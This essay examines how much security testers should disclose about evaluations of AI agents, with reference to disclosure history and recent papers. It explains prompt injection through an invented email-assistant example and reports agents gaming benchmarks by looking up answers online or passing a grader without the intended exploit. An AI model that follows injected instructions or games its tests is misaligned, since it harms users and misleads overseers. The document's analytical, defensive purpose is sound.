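# How much to disclose when publishing security evaluations of AI agents

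## What a security evaluation of an AI agent reports

A security evaluation of an AI agent is a test in which people or programs attack the agent and record how often the attack works. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act (send mail, run code, browse the web) as well as answer. The main result is usually a percentage, which applies only to the product version, setup and attack tested. Readers need those details to check the result, but attackers can use some of them too, so people disagree about how much testers should publish.

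### The parts of an agent

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, divides an agent into layers. The model at the centre only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that turns it into an agent by passing it inputs and carrying out its tool calls. Tools are the functions the harness can run, permissions determine what those tools may access, and safeguards are checks that can stop an input or an action. The operator, the company that offers the agent to users, also writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before any user speaks to it. All of this, together with the agent's memory and the sampling settings that control how random the model's output is, makes up the configuration. The model version is separate from the configuration and identifies the exact dated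 release of the model, which a product name often doesn't specify.

Suppose a company sells an email assistant. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A message from a stranger arrives overnight, and the assistant does nothing with it until the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The harness then combines the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request into one text and passes it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a structured request, in this case to read the inbox. The harness confirms that the assistant has permission to read mail, fetches the messages, runs a scanner over them and adds their text to the model's input. The model then either writes the summary or makes another tool call, perhaps to send mail. If the call is to send mail, the permissions determine whether the harness sends the message at once or asks the user first.

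Some products add a second check at this last step. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes both scanners that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls before they run.

When a company's AI agent reads a stranger's message, the model processes it in the same stream of text as the company's own instructions. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If the attack works, the agent follows them as though the user had asked, and might forward a month of private messages to an outsider. Anthropic notes that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that summarises it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation calls prompt injection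 "agent hijacking" in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

Whether an injected instruction does any damage depends on what the agent can do as well as on the model. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the forwarding attack needs an agent that can read mail from strangers, open private messages and send mail. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, the attack fails, even if the model would have followed the instruction.

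### What the percentage counts

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Testers compute this rate in several ways.

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as an attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models, making 271,588 attempts after duplicates were removed. Participants could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The paper divides successes by all attempts, which gives an overall success rate of about 3%. Dividing by submissions would have given about 13%.

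Other testers count goals instead of attempts. They give the attacker many tries at each goal and count the goal as achieved if any try succeeds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how much this can inflate the reported success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, the number used in one study they re-examined, that chance is 98%. They also found that published definitions of the rate are often ambiguous, and that the code released with a study often omits the calculation.

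Anthropic reports success rates both per attempt and per scenario for one of its coding tests. With the injection scanners off, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario and succeeded at least once in 31 of 40. Readers need both figures to infer that the successes clustered in the weaker scenarios. If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in all 40.

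A person or program also has to decide what counts as a success. In the competition, most scenarios used two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's reply to the user concealed it. Judges make mistakes, and the kinds of mistakes can differ between systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more successes than it wrongly counts on the first system and does the reverse on the second.

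Even a perfect judge needs a definition of a successful attack. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a review of the field, distinguishes between influence on the model, redirection of the agent, and verified impact on a system. For the email assistant, these might be a summary that repeats the attacker's wording, a request to send a message, and a message that was sent. Testers who count the first will report a higher success rate than testers who count only the last.

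### The assumed attacker

A threat model states the testers' assumptions about the attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for machine learning in general, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They insist on one because, without it, no experiment can properly contradict a claim of security. For example, a company's claim that its assistant "resists injection" is too vague to test unless the company specifies the attacker.

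Participants in the competition controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. They saw the whole conversation up to that point, knew which action they had to trigger and could see which tools the agent had used, though not the full tool definitions. Real attackers would usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least robust.

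The choice of threat model can also change which product looks worst. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents as combinations of a model and a harness. When the attacker was a third party who hid instructions for the agent, agents built on Google's ADK framework were the most vulnerable, at 55.7%. When the attacker was the user, the OpenClaw harness running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate, at 59.6%.

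An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against the particular system and defence under test. Carlini and colleagues regard evaluations without such attacks as "of very limited utility", because existing attacks were developed against older defences and may fail against a new one for reasons that a determined attacker would quickly get around. The results therefore depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. In Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 on the same 40 scenarios rose from 9.26% to 56.87% when the security company Gray Swan replaced its automated attacker with one trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic specifies that the first attacker was trained against earlier Claude models and that Gray Swan then used it unchanged. It had adapted to the scenarios but not to the new model, and a fully adaptive attacker might do better.

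### What the testers could disclose

The email assistant runs on a dated release of a commercial model, with the vendor's default sampling settings and no memory between sessions. It has three tools, which read, search and send mail. It may read and search the whole mailbox without asking, but it needs the user's confirmation to send mail to anyone the user hasn't written to before. A scanner checks incoming mail for injected instructions, while the confirmation rule is the only check on outgoing mail. The system prompt is about 900 words long.

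An outside security firm writes 100 different emails containing injected instructions and tries each one once. Its testers know what the product does but have not seen the system prompt. They do not revise an email after it fails, so the attack is not adaptive. They count an attempt as successful if the assistant sends a message the user did not request. Twelve of the 100 attempts succeed.

In its report, the firm could disclose any of the following, listed roughly from least to most revealing.

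| Item | For the email assistant | Kind of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Headline rate | 12% | Result |
| Number of trials and attempts | 100 emails, one attempt each | Result |
| Model version | The dated release | Target |
| Safeguards in use | Scanner on incoming mail, none on outgoing | Target |
| Tools and permissions | Read, search, send; no confirmation for past correspondents | Target |
| Full system prompt | All 900 words | Target |
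| Attack texts | The 100 emails, including the 12 that worked | Attack |
| Transcripts | Every input, output and tool call in each run | Attack, with target details inside |

Publishing the second row has almost no downside, and it helps readers judge how precise a measured success rate is. A measured rate of 12% on 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 20%, at the 95% confidence level. With 120 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would shrink to roughly 10% to 14%.

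Researchers differ on how far down the table reporting should go. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting model and harness versions, permissions, the computing budget, the exact boundary between trusted and untrusted parts, and how well the agent does its ordinary work. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) proposes a template that covers the model, tools, memory, guardrails, degree of autonomy and threat model, along with a bundle of configurations and sample traces of failures. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* goes nearly to the bottom of the table. It recommends reporting prompts, the starting state of the agent's memory and full execution traces, because the same prompt and model can lead to different behaviour once memory or tool responses change.

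A report can also disclose only part of an item. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls for hashes of the prompts, which are short fingerprints that let someone who already has a prompt confirm that the testers used it, without revealing it to anyone else. *CoSec* (2026), a benchmark of agent security, lists the settings of all 13 configurations tested but omits login credentials and the addresses of the servers that handled the requests. Readers lose little from this omission because they don't need another team's credentials to repeat its test.

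The last column of the table separates target details from attack details, the distinction that matters most for the arguments about disclosure. Target details describe the system under test, including its model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and safeguards. Attack details are the attack texts, templates, code and full transcripts. Target details identify the product that the 12% describes, and an attacker would have to do some further work to make use of them. The 12 successful emails are attack details that are ready to use, and they may also work on other companies' assistants. Full transcripts normally contain target details too, such as the system prompt and the tool definitions.

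Testers can release the test setup without the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues published their test environment, but the only attack texts they included were 95 attacks on one open model, none of which had worked on any closed model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) releases the harness and the method but withholds the full attack suites and the results for each scenario until the final version of the paper is public.

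### Who reads it

A buyer, such as a law firm choosing an assistant for its staff, wants to know whether the 12% figure would hold for its own mailboxes. CAISI sees comparative results as useful for this kind of choice, but they help only if the tested set-up resembles the one being bought. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported in early 2026 that the model Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, while in a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Many buyers have no such figures because few developers publish them.

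The company that makes the assistant can rewrite the system prompt or tighten the permissions, and the company that makes the underlying model can retrain it, so both want the 12 emails and the transcripts early. A regulator mainly needs to check that the firm tested the product now on sale and that two companies' percentages measure the same thing. Researchers want to repeat the test on this assistant and run it on others, which requires nearly everything in the table.

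Attackers can read the same document. Someone planning to steal mail would find the headline rate mildly encouraging and could use the details about the confirmation rule and the missing check on outgoing messages. They could also reuse the 12 emails instead of writing new ones.

People disagree about which of these items the testers should publish, withhold, or show only to approved reviewers. They also disagree about whether the companies that can fix the assistant should hear about the 12 successes before the public does, and how long the public should then wait.

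## The case for publishing the full configuration

People who want testers to publish everything argue that a security claim is only an assertion if nobody can rerun the test behind it. If the firm that tested the email assistant reports its 12% figure but leaves out the model version, the system prompt and the 100 emails, outsiders can't repeat the test or find mistakes in it. They have to trust the firm, which the assistant's maker may be paying.

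Omitting the configuration matters because it often has a large effect on results, according to evidence collected by Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*. On a benchmark of mobile-app programming, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those figures measure ability, and safety results can change even more. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its models' propensity to compromise computer systems outside the scope of a test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran in a production harness with a production system prompt instead of the research set-up. Gertler and colleagues warn that this result comes from one evaluation and does not provide a general multiplier. Still, anyone who saw a single figure from that evaluation would need to know which set-up produced it.

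Buyers have the same need, since a law firm's copy of the assistant might run on a newer model or send mail without asking. A vendor's security documents may also cover something other than what the buyer is installing. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, its announcement mostly dealt with prompt injection by referring readers to a document about an earlier product. In *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, called the lack of detail his biggest complaint about the launch. He had also said he wouldn't trust any browser agent until security researchers had given it "a very thorough beating". OpenAI's security chief posted a much fuller account within days of the launch.

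Detail also helps the people who build defences. SecAlign is an openly published method for training models to ignore injected instructions, and its developers had reported almost no loss of usefulness. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) retested it on larger models and on agent tasks. One model scored 62.2% on ordinary web-navigation tasks without the defence and 45.9% with it. This was partly because SecAlign's training examples put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. After the team varied the position and made one other change, the score rose to 59.5%. This supports publication less than it seems to, because all four researchers had also worked on SecAlign and would have known the recipe anyway. But they released the new model weights and code, so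 people outside the team can look for other mistakes.

### Full disclosure and the vendor's incentives

The remaining argument, that secrecy shields vendors from criticism, is much older than AI agents. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing software flaws "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. In reply, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about vulnerabilities (*Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, 2001).

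Schneier's *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) argues for full disclosure, which means making the details of a flaw public. Secrecy only works if attackers can't find flaws independently and companies will spend money to repair flaws that nobody knows about, and Schneier thinks both assumptions are false. He argues that companies treat flaws as a public-relations problem because the harm falls mostly on the software's users, so researchers have to make that problem worse to get flaws fixed.

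Schneier supports this with a short history. Researchers first reported flaws to companies privately, and the companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Companies started fixing flaws only once researchers published full details. He concludes that public scrutiny is "the only reliable way to improve security". His account comes from experience and includes no data on repair times, but the incentive he describes applies to AI agents too, because the client bears most of the harm when an assistant forwards the client's mail to a stranger.

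Schneier was writing about flaws, which in an agent evaluation are attack details such as the 12 successful emails. His argument gives much less reason to publish a system prompt that contains no flaw. To justify publishing target details, advocates of openness usually draw on cryptography.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. Petitcolas (2023) explains in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* that the one now named after him requires a cipher's security to rest only on the choice of key. The cipher should stay secure even if an enemy steals everything else, including the method of encryption. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Kerckhoffs also wanted keys to be easy to change. Petitcolas draws from these two requirements the general rule that any secret is a possible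 point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

A cipher can stay secure when its method is public because the key is too hard to guess. A key of 128 random bits has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A computer that tried a trillion keys every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all, and knowing the method doesn't shorten the search if the cipher is sound. If a key leaks, its owners can generate another and keep using the same cipher.

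The email assistant has no such margin. The testers hadn't seen its system prompt, and 12 of their 100 emails worked anyway. If each new email had the same 12% chance, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to succeed once. This raises the question of what could serve as the key in an agent.

Passwords and access tokens are random, and the operator can replace them in minutes, but they protect the mailbox against someone trying to log in. Prompt injection doesn't require a login, because the agent already has access and the attacker only has to redirect it.

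A system prompt makes a poor secret, although some operators rely on it as one. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) describes a bank chatbot whose hidden instructions include internal routes to the bank's services and rules about which users may do what. An attacker extracts parts of these instructions by questioning the chatbot repeatedly, and learns how the bank handles privileged requests. Schneier (2002) argues in *Crypto-Gram* that anything that must stay secret for a system to be secure is part of its key. By that test, the bank's prompt is part of the key, but it is a bad key because the chatbot has to read it in every conversation and can repeat it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises against treating system prompts as secrets at all.

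A company can also keep its model's weights secret, which probably makes attacks harder. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) applies Kerckhoffs's principle by assuming that the attacker knows the agent's prompt templates, tool descriptions and conventions for calling tools. It treats access to the weights separately, because an attacker who has them can calculate which changes to an injected text would make the model more likely to obey. But a company can't replace a model's weights as easily as it can replace a leaked key, and the developers of open models have already published theirs.

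An agent therefore has no equivalent of a cipher's key to protect it from prompt injection, but it can have rules that hold even when the attacker knows them. Suppose the harness blocks mail to any new address until the user approves it. Reading that rule doesn't let an attacker get around it, though it does show where to look for gaps, such as the exemption for past correspondents. By contrast, an attacker with an exact copy of a scanner could test emails against it in private until one got through. Publishing the full configuration is therefore less risky when an agent's security comes from enforced permissions than when it relies on a model or scanner to recognise attacks.

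Schneier saw the same difficulty outside cryptography, in airline security. He wrote that it depends on dozens of secrets, from the design of the cockpit door to the settings of the bomb detectors, and that nobody can compress them into a single key. He took this as a sign that the system was fragile, and advised designers to keep as few secrets as they could.

### Assuming the attacker knows is different from telling everyone

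Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to stay secure even if its design is published, but Schneier is explicit that it does not by itself require anyone to publish. He thinks publication is worthwhile only if many people are able and willing to examine the system, and other builders on the same side can learn from its mistakes. Cryptography meets both conditions. Missile guidance fails the second, because those who would gain most from the details are potential enemies.

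AI agents meet both conditions fairly well. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed drew hundreds of people, and thousands of companies are building agents that could fail in similar ways. But many attackers would read the same publications, so deciding whether to publish details about agents remains what Schneier calls a trade-off.

The distinction gives testers an option that people in this debate tend to overlook. The firm could ask for the assistant's system prompt under a confidentiality agreement, attack the assistant with full knowledge of it, and publish the resulting rate without the prompt. That rate would show what might happen after a leak, which the 12% figure doesn't. Outsiders still couldn't rerun the test, and they would have to trust the firm's account of how hard it tried.

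Some vendors regard their private knowledge as an advantage worth keeping. OpenAI, describing its work on Atlas in December 2025, listed "deep understanding of our defenses" and access to its own models' internals among the things that would keep it ahead of outside attackers. Publishing would give away part of that lead. Advocates of openness would be right to answer that a defence that depends on the lead fails Kerckhoffs's test, but that doesn't give the vendor a better defence to use in the meantime.

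### What researchers ask for and what they release

Recent papers on agent evaluation largely agree about what testers should record. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, from September 2026, reviews 66 studies and looks closely at 22 in which researchers attacked an agent and released at least some of their material. It recommends that testers record prompts, memory and traces, along with the model's version and settings, the tools' versions and permissions, the environment's starting state and, where there are several agents, how they connect.

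*AI Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends disclosing the number of retries and any human help, and reporting several runs with varied prompts instead of the best one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* adds the identity and prompts of any model used as a judge.

Gertler and colleagues also want a record of changes. An agent that can edit its own files might loosen one of its tests, give a new tool write permission, and then switch off the approval step for that tool. Each change could look minor, and a description written at release would include none of them. Their proposed record covers the configuration at the start of a run, every material change during it, and the state at the end. They expect leaderboards to drive adoption by refusing undocumented entries, and large buyers to do so by putting the requirement in their contracts.

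What researchers actually release is more lopsided. The listing of the 22 studies in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* gives these totals:

| Material released | Studies (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Attack prompts, payloads or tools for generating them | 22 |
| Code | 20 |
| Datasets or test cases | 15 |
| Evaluation scripts, configurations or harnesses | 8 |

No study has a mark in all four rows. Every team released attack material, which is what an attacker would most want, but barely a third released anything listed as an evaluation script or configuration. The true share is probably higher. AgentDojo, a widely used test environment, has no mark in that row, but Hofer and colleagues built on its public framework and used its functions to check whether attacks had succeeded. The review selected only studies that had released something, so these counts can't show how open the field is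 as a whole.

Not every paper that calls for thorough documentation calls for full publication. Gertler and colleagues think that public records can leave out source code and private prompts, as long as the tester keeps them for authorised reviewers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* asks for configurations but advises against releasing attack texts or sensitive tool settings that would allow immediate misuse.

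### Publishing attacks on agents in use

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (May 2026), Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues explained why they decided to release their attacks. They tested four open-source agents that run on users' own machines and can read users' files and send messages for them. They tried 16 attack scenarios, counting each as a success if it worked within three trials. All 16 succeeded against OpenClaw, the best known of the four, and seven succeeded against IronClaw, which its developers had designed with security as a main goal.

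The paper gives the exact version of each agent and every departure from the default settings, and its results show why readers need these details. The main experiment used an open Qwen model. When the team put GPT-5.5 into OpenClaw instead, the attacks succeeded in only five of the 16 scenarios. The team didn't rewrite the failed attacks for the new model, so a persistent attacker might do better. Still, a reader who knew only that OpenClaw had failed every test would have the wrong idea about many installations.

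Pirch and colleagues committed to releasing their test framework, the set-up instructions and all the attack test cases. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the test cases, but judge that the benefit to security outweighs this risk. They argue that earlier papers had already documented these kinds of attack, that their own paper proposes defences, and that developers can use the tests to check their own agents. They don't support this judgement with any measurement of misuse. It is also easier to make about open-source agents, since attackers can already read the code.

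The team told the four developers about the weaknesses and said it would provide the materials "after paper acceptance". The paper, which briefly describes each attack, was public before then. But acceptance depends on a conference's reviewers, who may finish long before or long after the developers have fixed anything.

That gap in time is the main objection to publishing everything. If the security firm posted its 12 successful emails this afternoon, the assistant's maker might need weeks to improve its scanner, and until then anyone could send copies of them to the assistant's users. Some weaknesses may have no complete fix. Pirch and colleagues found that some of the things agents do "remain insecure by design".

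Schneier concedes that full disclosure informs attackers at the same time as everyone else, but replies that attackers may have known already, and that users who hear about a flaw can protect themselves and put pressure on the vendor. This is fairly convincing for target details. A law firm that learns that the assistant writes to past correspondents without asking can turn off sending altogether, and that fact alone seems unlikely to save an attacker much work. The reply is weaker for the 12 emails. Users don't need the exact wording to protect themselves, but an attacker who has it can skip writing an attack. Experiments can measure how much that helps the attacker.

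The argument about incentives also doesn't require the firm to post the emails today. The security blog Shostack + Friends, in *"Faux" Disclosure* (2006), objected that Schneier had overlooked that the threat of full disclosure is what makes vendors act. By 2007 Schneier was calling it a good idea to give the vendor a head start, as long as researchers remained free to publish if the vendor did nothing.

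## The case for withholding details that help attackers

A head start gives the vendor time, but once the head start ends, the details are permanently public. Suppose the security firm posts its 12 successful emails and then learns that they also work on other companies' assistants. The firm can't take the emails back, because other people will have copied them. If it had kept them private, it could still publish them later.

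This asymmetry matters most when the testers expect to learn something by waiting, such as whether the vendor can improve its scanner or how many other products share the weakness. It matters little for details that could hardly hurt anyone, such as the number of attempts. Waiting also has a downside, because law firms keep buying assistants in the meantime. So irreversibility is a reason to withhold a detail only if publishing it could do real harm.

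### Why published attacks can do lasting harm

Copying the firm's 12 emails takes no skill beyond sending mail. Canada's industry department, ISED, makes a similar point about jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get a model past its safety rules. Its *What information should AI evaluators share?* warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a "step-by-step adversarial playbook" for the models tested.

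A conventional software exploit often depends on a flaw in one program, but jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) points out that they therefore remain usable across a broad range of systems.

Schneier's argument for full disclosure assumed that vendors could repair what researchers exposed. That is less true of prompt injection, and the Frontier Model Forum describes research on the problem as still maturing. The assistant's maker could block the 12 emails within a day, but the assistant could still be vulnerable to a new one. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix individual jailbreaks once they hear of them. But if a model's weights are public, the developer can't apply the fix to copies that people have already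 downloaded.

### What MLCommons published and what it kept

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that produces industry benchmarks, released a jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. For the benchmark, it sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime and indiscriminate weapons. Each request was sent both in plain form and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge marked 11.08% of the answers to plain requests as unsafe, and 18.65% of the answers to rewritten ones.

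The benchmark tests chat models that answer a single message, not agents, so its developers never had to decide whether to publish a list of tools or permissions. They did explain what they published, what they withheld from the public and why. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions.

| Part of the benchmark | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
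|---|---|---|
| Systems | Names of the eight models | Full records of the test settings |
| Attacks | Broad categories and how MLCommons chose them | Which attacks it used, the rewritten prompts, the code |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rubric, rules for a violation, error rates | Component models, their prompts, decision thresholds |
| Results | Overall grade for each model; rates by hazard and by attack category, pooled across models | The records behind each model's results for each hazard and attack category |

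Almost everything in the right-hand column concerns the attacks or the judge. Maple and colleagues include system versions among the details testers may publish. The paper does leave out some details about the targets, namely the sampling settings and prompt templates that MLCommons recorded. Even so, the benchmark is a poor precedent for withholding an agent's version or permissions.

The case for withholding the attacks is weaker here than it would be for the firm's 12 emails. MLCommons took all its attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find the originals. But MLCommons also tried various settings of each attack on three models and kept the ones that succeeded most often, and a list of those would save an attacker some work.

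### Different rules for different hazards

Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause, instead of the harm they thought typical. For each hazard, they considered how severe, widespread and reversible that harm could be. They also asked whether the content has any lawful use, whether attackers are short of information or of physical materials, and how sophisticated the likely attackers are.

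The question about materials matters because some would-be attackers already know what to do but can't get the ingredients, so learning which model will answer their questions doesn't help them much. For indiscriminate weapons, the team concluded that specialised knowledge is a barrier and that the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and hard to contain. It therefore expects never to publish more detail on this hazard than results pooled across all the models.

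MLCommons expects to publish each model's results for child sexual exploitation in later releases, although this is the one hazard whose content has no lawful purpose. It changed its decision because child-safety experts said the results would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

MLCommons does not currently publish any model's results for individual hazards. One of its member organisations suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error, but the benchmark can't yet provide proper ones. Its judge outputs only "violating" or "non-violating", with no measure of confidence, so a margin would account for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes.

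The sample is also small, with each model answering 24 plain requests per hazard. If one answer is unsafe, the measured rate is about 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 20%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes that the judge is always right and that the requests are a random sample, and they weren't chosen at random.

MLCommons is withholding these figures largely because they might be wrong, a reason unrelated to how dangerous the attacks are. A wrong figure published with a model's name would be as hard to retract as a published attack. This reason is sound, but it will no longer apply once the measurement improves.

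### Published tests stop measuring

Evaluators have another reason for secrecy, which would apply even if no attacker read their reports. Developers train models on public text, which can include published tests, and a model may then do well because it has seen the questions. A developer might also deliberately tune a model to the test, or tune it to score well with a published judge, which is why MLCommons keeps its judge's prompts private. Partly for the same reason, MLCommons tested only open models, which let it control who retained the prompts.

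*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) scored 26 popular AI benchmarks on how well they protect users from wrong conclusions, with longevity as one of five dimensions. The median longevity score was 5 out of 100, according to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026). MLCommons' own AILuminate safety benchmark, which it runs privately with prompts held in reserve, scored 75. That score deserves some caution because several of the scoring framework's developers also worked on the jailbreak benchmark, although MLCommons calls the framework independent.

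Agents can also spoil a test while taking it. CAISI searched the logs of its own agent evaluations for cheating, and people checked the successful cases. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from past competitions in which the agent has to find a secret string, CAISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a puzzle by looking up the answer or a walkthrough online three times, and OpenAI's o3 once. On the 498 tasks it ran from SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in real software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code where the bug was already fixed.

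CAISI distinguishes this kind of cheating, in which the agent finds the answer during the test, from training contamination. It can therefore happen even on a benchmark released after the model. In November 2025, CAISI reported that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks. On Cybench, only the more capable models managed it, so newer agents may well do it more often.

These cases of cheating are weaker evidence for withholding than they first appear. The answers came from competitors' write-ups and public code, so keeping the benchmark private might not have prevented the cheating, but cutting off internet access would have. Keeping a benchmark private also doesn't fix badly designed grading. On a non-public version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit known software flaws, several models satisfied the automatic grader without exploiting the intended flaw.

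None of these tests involved prompt injection, but the firm's emails could lose their value in a similar way. If the assistant's maker trains its scanner on the 12 that worked, next year's version may block all 12 but be hardly any better at blocking new ones. ISED suggests keeping part of a test set private to check for this. Suppose the firm had published 50 of its emails and kept the other 50 private. If next year's assistant resisted all the public emails but failed on six of the private ones, the maker probably tuned it to the public ones. According to ISED, evaluators need to hold back a large share because developers can use published examples to generate more training data.

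This argument gives the firm a reason to withhold attack texts and judges' prompts, but not the assistant's permissions. A developer already knows its own product's permissions, so it learns nothing about the test from seeing them published.

### Asking for configurations while holding some back

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety, recommends that testers provide configurations, tool versions, sandbox images, random seeds and scenario definitions to make results reproducible. The next passage advises them not to release attack strings or "sensitive tool configurations that enable immediate misuse".

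The survey doesn't explain how to tell a sensitive configuration from an ordinary one. For the email assistant, an evaluation can clearly publish the version of the mail-reading tool but not a working access token. The rule that lets the assistant write to past correspondents without asking is harder to classify. Readers need it because it may account for some of the 12 successes, but it also shows an attacker where the assistant is least protected.

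The words "immediate misuse" can be read to cover the 12 emails, which an attacker could use as they are, but not the exemption. An attacker who learns about the exemption still has to write an email that works. On that reading, testers would publish most target details and withhold credentials and attack texts. The survey also recommends releasing security-relevant details in stages, which would let the firm withhold the exemption until the maker had closed it.

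ISED makes nearly the same division. It recommends that evaluators report the model version, sampling settings and system prompt, but withhold dangerous datasets, lessons from attacking the model, and test questions that could leak into training data. It also recommends varying the detail by audience and giving the most sensitive findings to developers and trusted public bodies. But its advice on jailbreak tests is broader. It tells evaluators to withhold anything in the metrics, protocol or test sets that could assist misuse, and a cautious evaluator could use that to justify publishing very little.

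### Secrecy can hide weak work

Critics of withholding details worry that it protects bad evaluations as well as the public. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024) described outside safety evaluations as often opaque. The UK AI Safety Institute, for example, had reported results for five models without naming them.

The MLCommons benchmark names its models, but its results don't fit the error rates reported for its judge. When its developers compared the judge with human labels, it had passed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged safe answers at that rate in the benchmark, it would have marked at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, even if every one was harmless. It marked only 18.65% unsafe under attack, so it must have behaved quite differently on the benchmark's answers. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may vary between attacks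 and models, but an outsider can't work out what happened without the answers and the judge's settings.

After running the tests, they also discovered that one attack had used a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the eight models under test, to write its prompts. They disclosed the overlap and calculated that it didn't change the model's grade. No outsider could have spotted the overlap, because the attacks are secret. The team had faced the same problem as an outsider, when it couldn't always reproduce the attack success rates reported in earlier papers, partly because those papers defined success differently.

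Defenders of withholding can reply that these problems are public because MLCommons published its error rates and admitted the overlap. MLCommons argues that the method should be open even when the prompts are private, and here the open part was enough to expose a discrepancy. The reply is fair, but it depends on testers disclosing their own mistakes. MLCommons also points to its authorised reviewers. It reports that one member organisation has reviewed the attack code so far, though how much such private review is worth is a separate question.

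*Position* (2025), a paper on flaws in AI benchmarking, proposes sealed tests whose questions change regularly, together with "delayed transparency". For the firm, that could mean publishing its emails once it has written replacements. Outsiders could then check the old result without spoiling the next test, but publishing the old emails would be a bad idea if they still worked as attacks.

### Who decides what is dangerous

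The publisher usually decides what to withhold, and it may have an interest in the outcome. A vendor that tests its own assistant could call an embarrassing result too dangerous to release. Even a consortium has ties to the companies it tests. The MLCommons paper has an author affiliated with Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models it tested are Google's. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, and MLCommons picked models by a stated procedure based on download counts. ISED proposes that evaluators declare such relationships.

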